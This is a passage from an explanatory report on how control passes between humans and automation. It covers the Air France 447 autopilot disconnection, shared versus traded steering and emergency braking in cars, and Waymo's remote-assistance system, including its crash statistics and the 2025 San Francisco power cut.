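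The evidence that manual skill fades is weaker than the evidence for these losses of awareness. Bainbridge relied partly on studies in which experienced plant operators changed a setting smoothly while beginners overshot it, but those studies didn't follow the same people as they fell out of practice. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments mostly well, even when they said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the results suggest that hand flying alone would not restore all the skills that automation weakens.

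### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from the plane's recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed almost two years later.

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet. At around 2:00 the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in charge. The copilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the other had 6,547. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the BEA findings quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The airspeed readings no longer matched, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected.

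1. **The handback.** The copilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. The automatic thrust control had also disconnected, and the flight controls had switched to a mode with fewer protections against pilot error. The speed on the left-hand display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60.
2. **The climb.** The other copilot noticed that they were climbing and asked several times to descend. The copilot at the controls lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft continued to climb. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds.
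3. **The stall.** At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The usual way out of a stall is to lower the nose, but the copilot at the controls kept raising it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.
4. **The captain's return.** The captain came back at about 2:11:42. Shortly afterwards, all the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped, having sounded for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.
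5. **The impact.** The recordings ended at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was falling at almost 11,000 feet per minute with its nose still up.

The copilot in the right-hand seat recognized immediately that the autopilot had handed back control, so the signal was clear enough. But the crew had no time to prepare, and they had lost the instrument readings they needed to understand what was happening. The stall warning then made matters worse by going silent during the stall and coming back when the copilot did something helpful.

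The pilots' trades with each other were less clear. At 2:11:37 the copilot on the left said "controls to the left" and took over, but the other copilot took control back almost at once without announcing it. Two minutes later both were moving their sidesticks at the same time. Brooks and Sheridan's advice that a trade should be impossible to miss applies equally to trades between two people.

The copilots of Air France Flight 447 may never have learned the skill they needed, although the crash is often used as proof that automation makes pilots forget how to fly. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. However, the BEA's records show that each had done a simulator exercise with doubtful airspeed in the previous training season.

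Their working pattern also gave them little manual practice. In the previous six months, the copilot on the left had flown 204 hours but made only 11 take-offs and nine landings. That copilot had flown the outbound leg to Rio to keep up the recent experience the job required. Lack of practice may well have contributed to the accident, but its effect cannot be separated from those of missing training, surprise and confusing instruments.

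### Manual practice and the second pilot

Regulators have tried to reduce the risk mainly by having pilots practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low. Its training rules also require airline pilots to practice handling several of the problems that the crew of Flight 447 faced, including loss of reliable airspeed and a full stall, in a simulator. Bainbridge had recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time in a simulator. At cruising altitude the simulator is usually the only option, because rules for closely spaced traffic generally require an autopilot to hold altitude.

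Bainbridge also pointed out that practice has limits, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Bainbridge therefore argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The paper's final irony is that the most reliable automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators get the least experience of taking over.

Some manufacturers want fewer pilots in the cockpit, but US rules still require at least two on an airline flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency examined a more modest proposal, in which one pilot would handle the cruise alone while the other rested. In 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

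Flight 447 gives some support to that caution. The second pilot did not save the aircraft, but did notice the climb and ask to descend. A computer could back up a lone pilot in some emergencies. The Royal Australian Air Force describes an automatic landing system that safely handled a real emergency after an aircraft's cabin pressurization failed. Unreliable airspeed would be harder to handle, because a back-up computer that depended on the same frozen probes would have the same faulty readings as the autopilot that had just disconnected.

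## Cars with a driver: shared steering, traded steering and emergency braking

When an airliner's autopilot disconnects at cruising altitude, the crew usually has at least a few minutes to work out what is wrong. A driver may have only a second or two, has far less training, and often has nobody in the next seat to help. Carmakers have tried both of the 1978 arrangements, sharing and trading. In some cars the driver and a motor turn the steering wheel together, and in others a computer steers alone until the driver takes over. Most new cars also have a computer that brakes if the driver fails to.

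### How a driver and a motor steer together

In haptic shared control of steering, a camera usually finds the lane markings. A computer uses them to work out the right angle for the steering wheel, and a motor on the steering column pushes the wheel towards that angle. The further the wheel is from it, the harder the motor pushes. The steering wheel stays mechanically linked to the front wheels, so the driver and the motor steer the car together.

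With shared steering, a driver who is already following the lane feels almost nothing from the motor. A driver who moves over to give a cyclist room must push against the motor, then feels it pull back towards the middle of the lane until the car returns there. The system stays on throughout. Carmakers sell a basic version of this as lane-keeping assistance.

With traded steering, the computer keeps the car in its lane by itself and typically switches off as soon as the driver turns the wheel. The driver and computer exchange information through warnings, buttons and settings rather than through a continuous force on the steering wheel.

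*Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) explains that a car can also share steering without pushing on the driver's hands. A sensor reads how far the driver has turned the steering wheel, a computer combines that angle with its own, and a motor turns the front wheels by the result. The car may therefore steer differently from how the driver turned the wheel.

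### The blending rule

Wang and colleagues give a simple formula for the mixing:

u = a × (driver's input) + (1 − a) × (computer's input)

Here u is the car's actual steering angle, and a is the driver's share of the authority, from 0 to 1. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. The driver freezes with the wheel straight, at 0 degrees, while the computer calculates that the wheel should be 20 degrees to the left. If a is 0.75, the car steers 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 20, or 5 degrees to the left. If a is 0.25, it steers 15 degrees to the left.

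If a is 1, the driver has full control and the car goes straight on. If a is 0, the computer has full control and the car steers the whole 20 degrees. In trading, a takes only these two values, and a handover is the jump from 1 to 0. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes switching control of a robot arm as blending with a step function.

On a haptic steering wheel, the driver's arms and the motor act roughly like two springs that pull the wheel towards different angles, and the wheel settles where the pulls balance. The driver's share, a, is then the stiffness of the arms divided by the combined stiffness of arms and motor, so no computer sets it directly. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports a driving-simulator study at the University of Michigan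 that used a weak motor setting of 5.96 newton metres per radian and a strong one of 18.46. If the frozen driver's arms had a stiffness of 6, a would be about 0.5 with the weak setting and the wheel would settle at about 10 degrees. With the strong setting, a would be about 0.25 and the wheel would settle at about 15 degrees. These estimates leave out the wheel's own tendency to straighten. The main attraction of the method is that drivers can raise their share by tensing their arms and lower it by relaxing them, without pressing anything.

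When a computer does set the value of a, it needs a rule. Some designers fix the value. Others leave the driver in full control while the car is in a safe state, give the computer full control in a dangerous one, and blend the two in between. Another group gives drivers the most help when they have too much or too little to do. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, use a simulated F-16 fighter to demonstrate a weakness in rules that adjust themselves. Faulty assistance changes how the vehicle moves and how hard the pilot is working, so a rule that relies on those measurements can end up allowing more of the faulty assistance. They avoided this by comparing the flight with a prediction of how the pilot would have flown without help.

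### Which cars share and which trade

Most advanced systems on sale provide *partial automation*, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead while the driver stays responsible. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, sorted four such systems by what happens when the driver steers towards one side of the lane, for example to keep clear of a lorry.

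| System | When the driver steers within the lane | Hands-free on some roads | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | Yes | Shared when the driver steers, traded with hands off |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | No | Shared when the driver steers |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Switches off, and can return once the car is back in the middle | Yes | Traded |
| Tesla Autopilot | Switches off | No | Traded |

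All four trade control of the speed, because the computer sets it until the driver uses a pedal. The table covers cars from 2023 and early 2024. Carmakers can change this behaviour with new software, so a car sold under the same name in 2026 may work differently. The surest way to classify a car is to repeat the manoeuvre on an empty test track and see whether the lane centering stays on.

Drivers may not share the steering even when a car's design allows it. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of these cars, and between 66% and 76% of each group preferred to let the system handle the steering. Only 13% to 18% wanted to be involved. When a Nissan driver's hands only rest on the wheel, the driver is monitoring while the computer does all the steering.

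Most owners of all four makes also believed that their system stayed on while they steered, which was wrong for Tesla and General Motors. This undermines one argument for switching off, that drivers can more easily keep track of who is steering if only one party can steer at a time.

Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, describe the result of one such misunderstanding. Inagaki was testing a lane-keeping system on an expressway near Tokyo, acting as a tense driver who grips the wheel tightly. The car played a spoken message, which Inagaki did not catch. At the next gentle curve, the car went straight and crossed the lane line. The computer had inferred from the forces on the wheel that the driver was not taking an active part, and had handed back the steering without checking that the driver had accepted it.

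The design may still influence behaviour, even though owners can't describe it. Mueller and colleagues showed the owners videos of a drive past a pickup truck whose trailer was swaying in and out of its lane. 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners said they would have no hands on the wheel, compared with 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of General Motors owners. Ford and Nissan owners were also 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side, after adjustment for what they would do without the system. However, these are questionnaire answers, and people who like to steer may have chosen different cars.

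### The argument at Delft

For about ten years, David Abbink and Joost de Winter debated in front of their students at Delft University of Technology whether drivers should share control with a computer or trade it. In the version De Winter and colleagues published, Abbink argues for haptic sharing, De Winter for trading, and their colleague Bas Petermeijer proposes a compromise.

Abbink argues that drivers should never stop steering while the law blames them for a crash after the automation fails, because they must be able to correct a mistake immediately. Abbink agrees that trading control is better once a carmaker trusts its automation enough to accept the blame. The dispute is therefore about the period before carmakers do so, which most drivers are still in.

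Airlines already trade control successfully, but Abbink attributes this to conditions that drivers lack. Pilots are selected and trained at length, work in pairs, follow checklists and usually have more time. De Winter replies that airlines automated flying because nobody can steer precisely for hours and because automation saves fuel. De Winter thinks driving has more to gain in safety, since about 1.35 million people die on the world's roads each year, many because somebody was distracted or ran a red light.

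Petermeijer objects to part of that reply. The law makes drivers responsible for the car, so investigators will attribute nearly every crash to human error, and the number of these crashes does not show how many a computer would have avoided. Abbink cites almost 400 US crashes involving driver-assistance systems that carmakers reported between July 2021 and May 2022, but without the distance driven, this figure also cannot show whether these cars were more dangerous than others.

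The best experimental support for Abbink's view comes from Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*. In their simulator, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. According to de Winter and colleagues, the drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while every driver who had left it to the computer went off the road.

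De Winter questions how often the result would matter, without disputing the result itself. For it to matter, the sensors have to fail completely, at the worst possible moment, with a driver who does not realize that this can happen. Investigators also study such failures, and engineers can then fix the cause. This is a fair objection to using the experiment to estimate risk. But it does not answer Abbink's point about what drivers can do once a failure has happened, and engineers cannot fix a fault until they know about it.

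On ordinary roads, the benefit of sharing is small. Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012), in *Sharing control with haptics*, compared manual steering, shared steering and the same guidance with the driver's hands off the wheel. The car strayed least from its lane with shared steering. Abbink concludes that driver and computer together do better than either alone. But the motor was deliberately gentle, so the hands-off condition was a weak test of what a computer can do, and the experiment didn't include a system built for traded steering. De Winter points out that computers are already better than people at staying in the middle of a lane, so a designer who wanted only that would have no reason to involve the driver.

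Other simulator experiments found improvements of a few centimetres. In Melman, De Winter and Abbink (2017), drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 centimetres from the middle of the lane with manual steering and 7.4 with shared steering. In an earlier experiment by the three debaters, on a wider road, the average was 23 centimetres with manual steering and 14 and 16 with two kinds of sharing. Abbink accepts that these gains are modest and considers them a side benefit. On this view, the main purpose of sharing is to keep the driver ready for a failure, and an experiment on smooth steering cannot measure that readiness.

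When a driver and computer share the steering, they can also push the wheel in opposite directions, for example if the computer starts to overtake while the driver wants to stay in the lane. Trading control avoids this problem. Abbink compares the driver and computer to a rider and a horse, who learn each other's habits through the reins. De Winter answers that horse riding is difficult and dangerous. A computer could try to predict what the driver intends, but it will sometimes be wrong.

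Petermeijer and colleagues tested this kind of conflict on a real track, comparing traded and shared control with the same steering program. The program guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control could correct the path and leave the system on, but they had to push against the motor. De Winter and colleagues report that the drivers preferred sharing. Testing only one predictable kind of mistake may have favoured sharing, though, since drivers could see the parked car well in advance and had to correct the path only once.

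### Driving faster, trusting too much and switching off

People change how they behave when they get a safer machine. Researchers call this *behavioural adaptation*, and it can reduce the benefit engineers expected. When ships acquired radar in the mid-twentieth century, their crews sailed faster through busy waters. In a driving simulator, people drove faster with adaptive cruise control than without it.

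Sharing does not prevent this. In the 2017 experiment, drivers averaged 113.3 kilometres per hour with shared steering and 105.7 without it. A car at the higher speed carries about 15% more energy into a crash, and staying 1.3 centimetres closer to the middle of the lane seems too small a benefit to justify that. The increase in speed disappeared when the motor's force faded above a certain speed. Abbink therefore thinks good design can solve behavioural adaptation. De Winter would rather have a computer limit the speed directly.

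*Overtrust* means relying on automation more than its performance justifies. Inagaki and colleagues measured how quickly it develops in 20 students using a driving simulator. They drove with adaptive cruise control, which could brake gently by itself, but they had to brake if the car ahead slowed sharply. Without any alert, they took 1.62 seconds on average to start braking. After several drives with a reliable alert, this fell to 1.29 seconds. When the alert then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than before they had an alert.

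Half of the students got a second missed alert on the next drive, and reacted almost as fast as they had originally. But their trust ratings recovered soon after the alerts worked again, so one bad experience probably would not keep a driver watchful for long. Inagaki and colleagues concluded that a car needs a technical back-up for drivers who trust it too much.

In one of the first fatal crashes of a partially automated car, the driver ignored several warnings to hold the wheel before the car hit the side of a truck. Abbink expects shared steering to reduce overtrust, because drivers can feel through the wheel where the automation is working poorly. De Winter replies that the forces are often too small to notice, especially when the driver and the computer steer the same way, so a driver may not know that the system is on. Petermeijer adds that someone can keep both hands on the wheel while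 thinking about something else, and that there is little evidence yet that shared steering prevents this.

The opposite problem is *disuse*, in which people switch off a system that would have helped them. Frequent false alarms and a steering wheel that pushes back both cause it. In a study of cars already on the market, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the steering felt uncomfortable. This is a practical drawback of shared steering, because drivers who switch it off lose its help in an emergency.

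### Steering around an obstacle

De Winter's strongest evidence comes from emergencies, where drivers have little time to help. Bhardwaj and colleagues put 48 people aged 20 to 30 in a simulated car moving at 60 kilometres per hour. Pedestrians, deer or other cars entered the lane about one second ahead. The car could not brake, so a computer began to steer around them.

The 48 people were split into three groups of 16. In one group, control was traded: the computer disconnected the steering wheel during the manoeuvre and had full control. The other two groups shared control with the computer, one through the strong motor described earlier and the other through the weak one. Each person met eight obstacles while the computer was working, for a total of 128 per group. On the last drive, the computer failed. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other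 half, it swerved towards oncoming traffic although the lane was clear.

| What the computer did | Disconnected wheel | Strong motor | Weak motor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked properly | 0 of 128 hit | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Did nothing | 6 of 8 hit | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Swerved for no reason | 8 of 8 hit | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the computer worked, drivers made things worse by resisting it. The more influence they had over the steering, the more obstacles they hit. When the computer swerved for no reason, only the group with the weak motor could usually recover. People with the strong motor said they had recognized the mistake but could not overpower the motor in time. The differences in the middle row were not statistically significant, as expected with eight people in each cell. Disconnecting the wheel did not delay drivers when they had to take back control after a successful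 manoeuvre.

De Winter used the first and last rows to estimate how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the computer worked in 990 and swerved the wrong way in 10. With a disconnected wheel, there would be 10 collisions, all from swerving the wrong way. With the strong motor, there would be 55 collisions, 46 when the computer worked (990 × 6/128) and 9 when it swerved the wrong way (10 × 7/8). With the weak motor, there would be 228 collisions, 224 when the computer worked (990 × 29/128) and 4 when it swerved the wrong way (10 × 3/8).

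The same calculation with other levels of reliability gives these totals:

| Cases in which the computer works | Disconnected wheel | Strong motor | Weak motor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 1 | 48 | 227 |
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |

The size of trading's advantage depends heavily on the assumption that the computer is 99% reliable. At 99%, trading produces less than a fifth of the collisions that sharing through the strong motor does, but at 75% the two are almost equal. Sharing produces fewer collisions only when the computer fails in more than about a quarter of cases, so De Winter's conclusion does not require a nearly perfect computer.

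The estimate assumes that the computer's failures can be counted per emergency, but the computer in the experiment swerved when there was no emergency. Drivers spend almost all their time outside emergencies, so a faulty sensor has many more opportunities to cause a swerve then. If the computer handled every real emergency correctly, trading would lose its advantage at about 360 false swerves for every 1,000 real emergencies. For someone who needs an emergency manoeuvre once in ten years, that rate is one false swerve in about 28 years, which is a demanding standard for a sensor that has to monitor the road continuously.

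The comparison is harsh in one respect, because every false swerve in the simulator sent the car towards oncoming traffic, whereas many on real roads would send it into an empty lane. Bhardwaj and colleagues had also told people that the automation would always help them, which probably made the failures more surprising. They suggest a motor that pushes hard when the computer's confidence about the obstacle is high and gently when it is low. In the blending rule, a would fall as that confidence rose. This would help with false swerves only if the computer's confidence tended to be low when it was wrong.

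### Emergency braking as a back-up

Automatic emergency braking is the clearest example of the back-up role in an ordinary car. The computer calculates the *time to collision* by dividing the distance to the obstacle by the speed at which the car is approaching it. When this time drops below a set limit, the computer applies the brakes. De Winter and colleagues give 0.8 seconds as an example.

At 50 kilometres per hour, a car 0.8 seconds from a stationary obstacle is about 11 metres away. On a dry road, good brakes can slow it by about 8 metres per second every second. If they respond at once, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 kilometres per hour. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car 0.8 seconds away has 22 metres to brake and hits the obstacle at about 73 kilometres per hour. To prevent crashes at high speed, a system must therefore brake earlier, when there is a greater chance that the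 driver will still react. Researchers are also interested in emergency steering because, at higher speeds, it can avoid obstacles that are already too close for braking to prevent a crash.

Inagaki and colleagues used a computer simulation to compare ways to make the handover. Two cars were travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, 50 or 80 metres apart, when the front one braked hard. The car behind could sound an alert and leave the braking to the driver, sound an alert and brake if the driver had not responded after two seconds, or sound an alert and brake immediately. The simulated driver became less alert after either 10 or 20 uneventful slowdowns in a row.

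With 50 metres between the cars, immediate braking prevented every collision. Under one set of conditions, there were 1,280 collisions in 5,000 runs with the two-second wait when drivers relaxed after 10 slowdowns, but only 7 when they relaxed after 20. With the alert alone, there were 19 collisions when drivers relaxed after 20. A back-up that waits could therefore be worse than an alert if it makes drivers relax sooner. But the simulation left out unnecessary braking, which is the main drawback of acting immediately.

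Crash records suggest that automatic braking helps more than a warning alone. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warning and automatic braking. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead about 27% less often than cars with neither system, and cars that could also brake did so about 50% less often.

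Regulators have made this kind of trading compulsory. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024. In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set a deadline of September 2029 for new cars and light trucks, and required them to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. European rules also require emergency lane keeping, which steers only when the car is about to leave its lane. De Winter considers it significant that regulators have mandated emergency braking but not continuous shared steering.

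Abbink thinks emergency braking doesn't belong in the debate, because it acts only briefly, when the driver can no longer handle the situation, and can't follow another car in normal traffic. Drivers don't keep accelerating and rely on it to stop the car, so it doesn't cause the inattention that makes other kinds of trading dangerous. De Winter accuses Abbink of protecting the argument by excluding the best counterexample, and compares this to critics who stopped regarding chess as a test of intelligence once a computer had won.

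De Winter is right that emergency braking is trading under the 1978 definitions. But Abbink also has a sound reason for treating it separately, because the automation that Abbink criticizes relies on a person as the back-up, and a computer does not lose concentration as a person keeping watch does. The success of emergency braking is therefore good evidence for using a computer as the back-up, but almost no evidence for using a person. Much of the disagreement comes from calling both arrangements "trading".

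### Petermeijer's compromise

Petermeijer argues that whether sharing or trading works better depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a quiet motorway, trading works well because automation can detect problems early and give the driver plenty of time to take over. In busier and less predictable traffic, the automation may reach its limits without warning, and a driver who is already steering can correct it faster. In the most complex surroundings, such as a crowded city centre, even shared control will need to be switched off so that the driver steers alone.

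Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, as the company described it in 2021, fits the first case. It let drivers read or work on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and gave them 10 seconds to take over when it reached its limits. Petermeijer explains emergency braking in the same way. The traffic around the car may be complicated, but the decision is simple because the computer only has to detect that a crash is about to happen and brake hard.

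De Winter and colleagues illustrate the idea with a graph of how well manual, shared and traded control perform as complexity increases. They call the graph hypothetical, and nobody has measured the curves. Complexity also depends partly on the computer, since a junction that one system can't handle may be easy for another. They expect the curve for trading to move towards more complex roads as automation improves, and driverless taxis already work in city traffic that would fall under manual control on their graph. The time available for a takeover is probably a more useful guide, because engineers can measure it. Trading is reasonable if the car can reliably give ten seconds' notice or stop safely without the driver. Otherwise, the driver needs to be steering already.

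Designers can also combine sharing and trading. *Transitions of control authority between highly automated driving and manual control* (Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) explored using haptic shared control to soften the handback, because drivers need time to steady the car after an abrupt one. In the blending rule, a would rise gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022) compared a shared system with conventional partial automation during overtaking. The shared system had longer, smoother transitions and did better on safety and acceptance.

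## Robotaxis: a computer drives and a remote worker helps

Nobody sits in the driver's seat of a robotaxi, so the computer cannot hand the steering back when it reaches its limits. It has to carry on alone, stop, or get help from somebody elsewhere. The companies that run these cars keep staff in remote offices to provide that help.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February, when the fleet was 3,000, or about one worker for every 43 cars.

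### What happens when the car is unsure

Waymo explained the process in *Fleet response* (2024), and in more detail in a 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. A request goes roughly as follows:

1. The computer finds something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on.
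2. The request goes to a free worker with the right certification. The worker sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the computer has detected, and can rewind the pictures.
3. The computer stays in control and keeps reassessing the scene. In the vast majority of cases it settles the question before the worker replies.
4. Otherwise, the worker answers the question, tells the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.
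5. The computer checks the reply against what its sensors show, then follows it, delays or refuses. In one of Waymo's examples, it waited for a cyclist to pass before taking the proposed path.
6. The worker goes back into a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different city.

The whole exchange takes seconds on average. If the car still can't proceed, it stops, and Waymo may send someone to drive it away. Remote workers don't watch the cars between requests and can't steer them. The nearest exception is a tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can use it to prompt the car to move off the road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

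### Advice, sharing or handback

The 1978 scheme classifies the arrangement differently depending on the task. The computer does the steering and braking throughout, so a request for help does not hand that task back to a person. Finding a way past an obstacle counts as sharing under the 1978 wording, because the worker and the computer both contribute within the same few seconds. It does not count under Abbink and colleagues' narrower definition, because the worker only advises.

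| What happens | Who steers and brakes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Waymo worker says which lane the cones close | Computer | Advice |
| A Waymo worker proposes a path | Computer | Advice, or sharing under the 1978 wording |
| A Tesla worker drives the car remotely | Remote worker | Handback, so trading |
| A police officer gets in and moves the car | Police officer | Handback, so trading |

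"Advice" is the best single word for the help Waymo's remote workers give, but it can make them sound dispensable. At a traffic light with no power, a Waymo that has requested confirmation waits until a worker answers. This is close to level 5 on the ten-level scale, where the computer acts only if a person approves.

Tesla's remote workers can drive its cars. Tesla's letter to Markey describes this as a last resort, available only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and limited to 10 miles per hour. These workers are human back-up, ready to take over the driving. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote driving. Zoox, Nuro, May Mobility and the driverless-truck company Aurora told Markey that their staff can only guide the vehicle.

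Remote driving can free a stuck car when advice isn't enough, without anyone having to travel to it, but it needs a much better connection than advice does. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and 4 metres at 30. A Waymo worker who confirms that a lane is closed can be several seconds late without causing a collision, because the computer is still monitoring the road.

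### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In its safety data, Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
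| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that operators must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

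The 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Three more crashes would lower the reduction to 90%, which would still be large. Deaths alone are too rare to compare reliably at this mileage.

Another problem is that a car with a human driver always has somebody inside who could be injured, while Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. This probably makes Waymo's injury figures look better. But it cannot explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments depend much less on who is in the car and fell just as much. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%.

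The benchmark also includes people driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an insurance-claims study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so modern safety equipment accounts for little of the gap.

Comparisons that include milder crashes find smaller reductions. A 2024 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, as summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, judged which of the company's crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's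 *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate of such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% lower than for human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

These results apply to the kinds of places where Waymo operates, which Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped urban roads. They also measure the cars and remote workers together. The workers can do little to prevent an imminent collision, because their replies take seconds, but they may keep a car out of dangerous situations by answering a question correctly. Nobody has published crash rates for the same cars without remote workers.

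### How many workers a fleet needs

A robotaxi that stops and waits for help may avoid a crash but block a street. The wait can last seconds or half an hour, depending on how many other cars need help at that moment.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, and each needs a remote worker's help for one minute every two hours. These numbers are invented because the companies don't publish the real ones. The cars send 500 requests an hour, which take 500 minutes to answer and keep about 8 workers busy. If something makes every car need help ten times as often, the company needs about 83 workers.

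With 20 workers on duty, the company has more than twice the staff it needs on an ordinary day. But after the tenfold rise, about 83 requests arrive in the first minute and the workers can answer only 20. The queue grows until 760 cars are stuck and 240 are moving. Each moving car now sends a request every 12 minutes, so those 240 send 20 a minute, which is as many as the workers can answer. The average wait is then about 38 minutes. This example assumes that every car stops until it gets an answer. The queue would be considerably shorter if cars could resolve their own questions.

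The same arithmetic limits Waymo's arrangement. At one minute per request, 70 workers could keep up with 3,000 cars only if each car needed help no more than once every 43 minutes. A small pool of workers is enough because cars normally need help at different times and for different reasons.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes sent requests to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had kept from its early days.

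Waymo (2026) described what followed to California's Public Utilities Commission. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

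The count of 1,593 stops overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes cars held up in ordinary traffic. But the 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one, and Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because cars already stuck in traffic still had to get out of it.

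Some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out that some cars may have to be moved before others to clear such a jam, which is hard if remote workers deal with each car separately. More workers would shorten the queue but wouldn't fix this problem.

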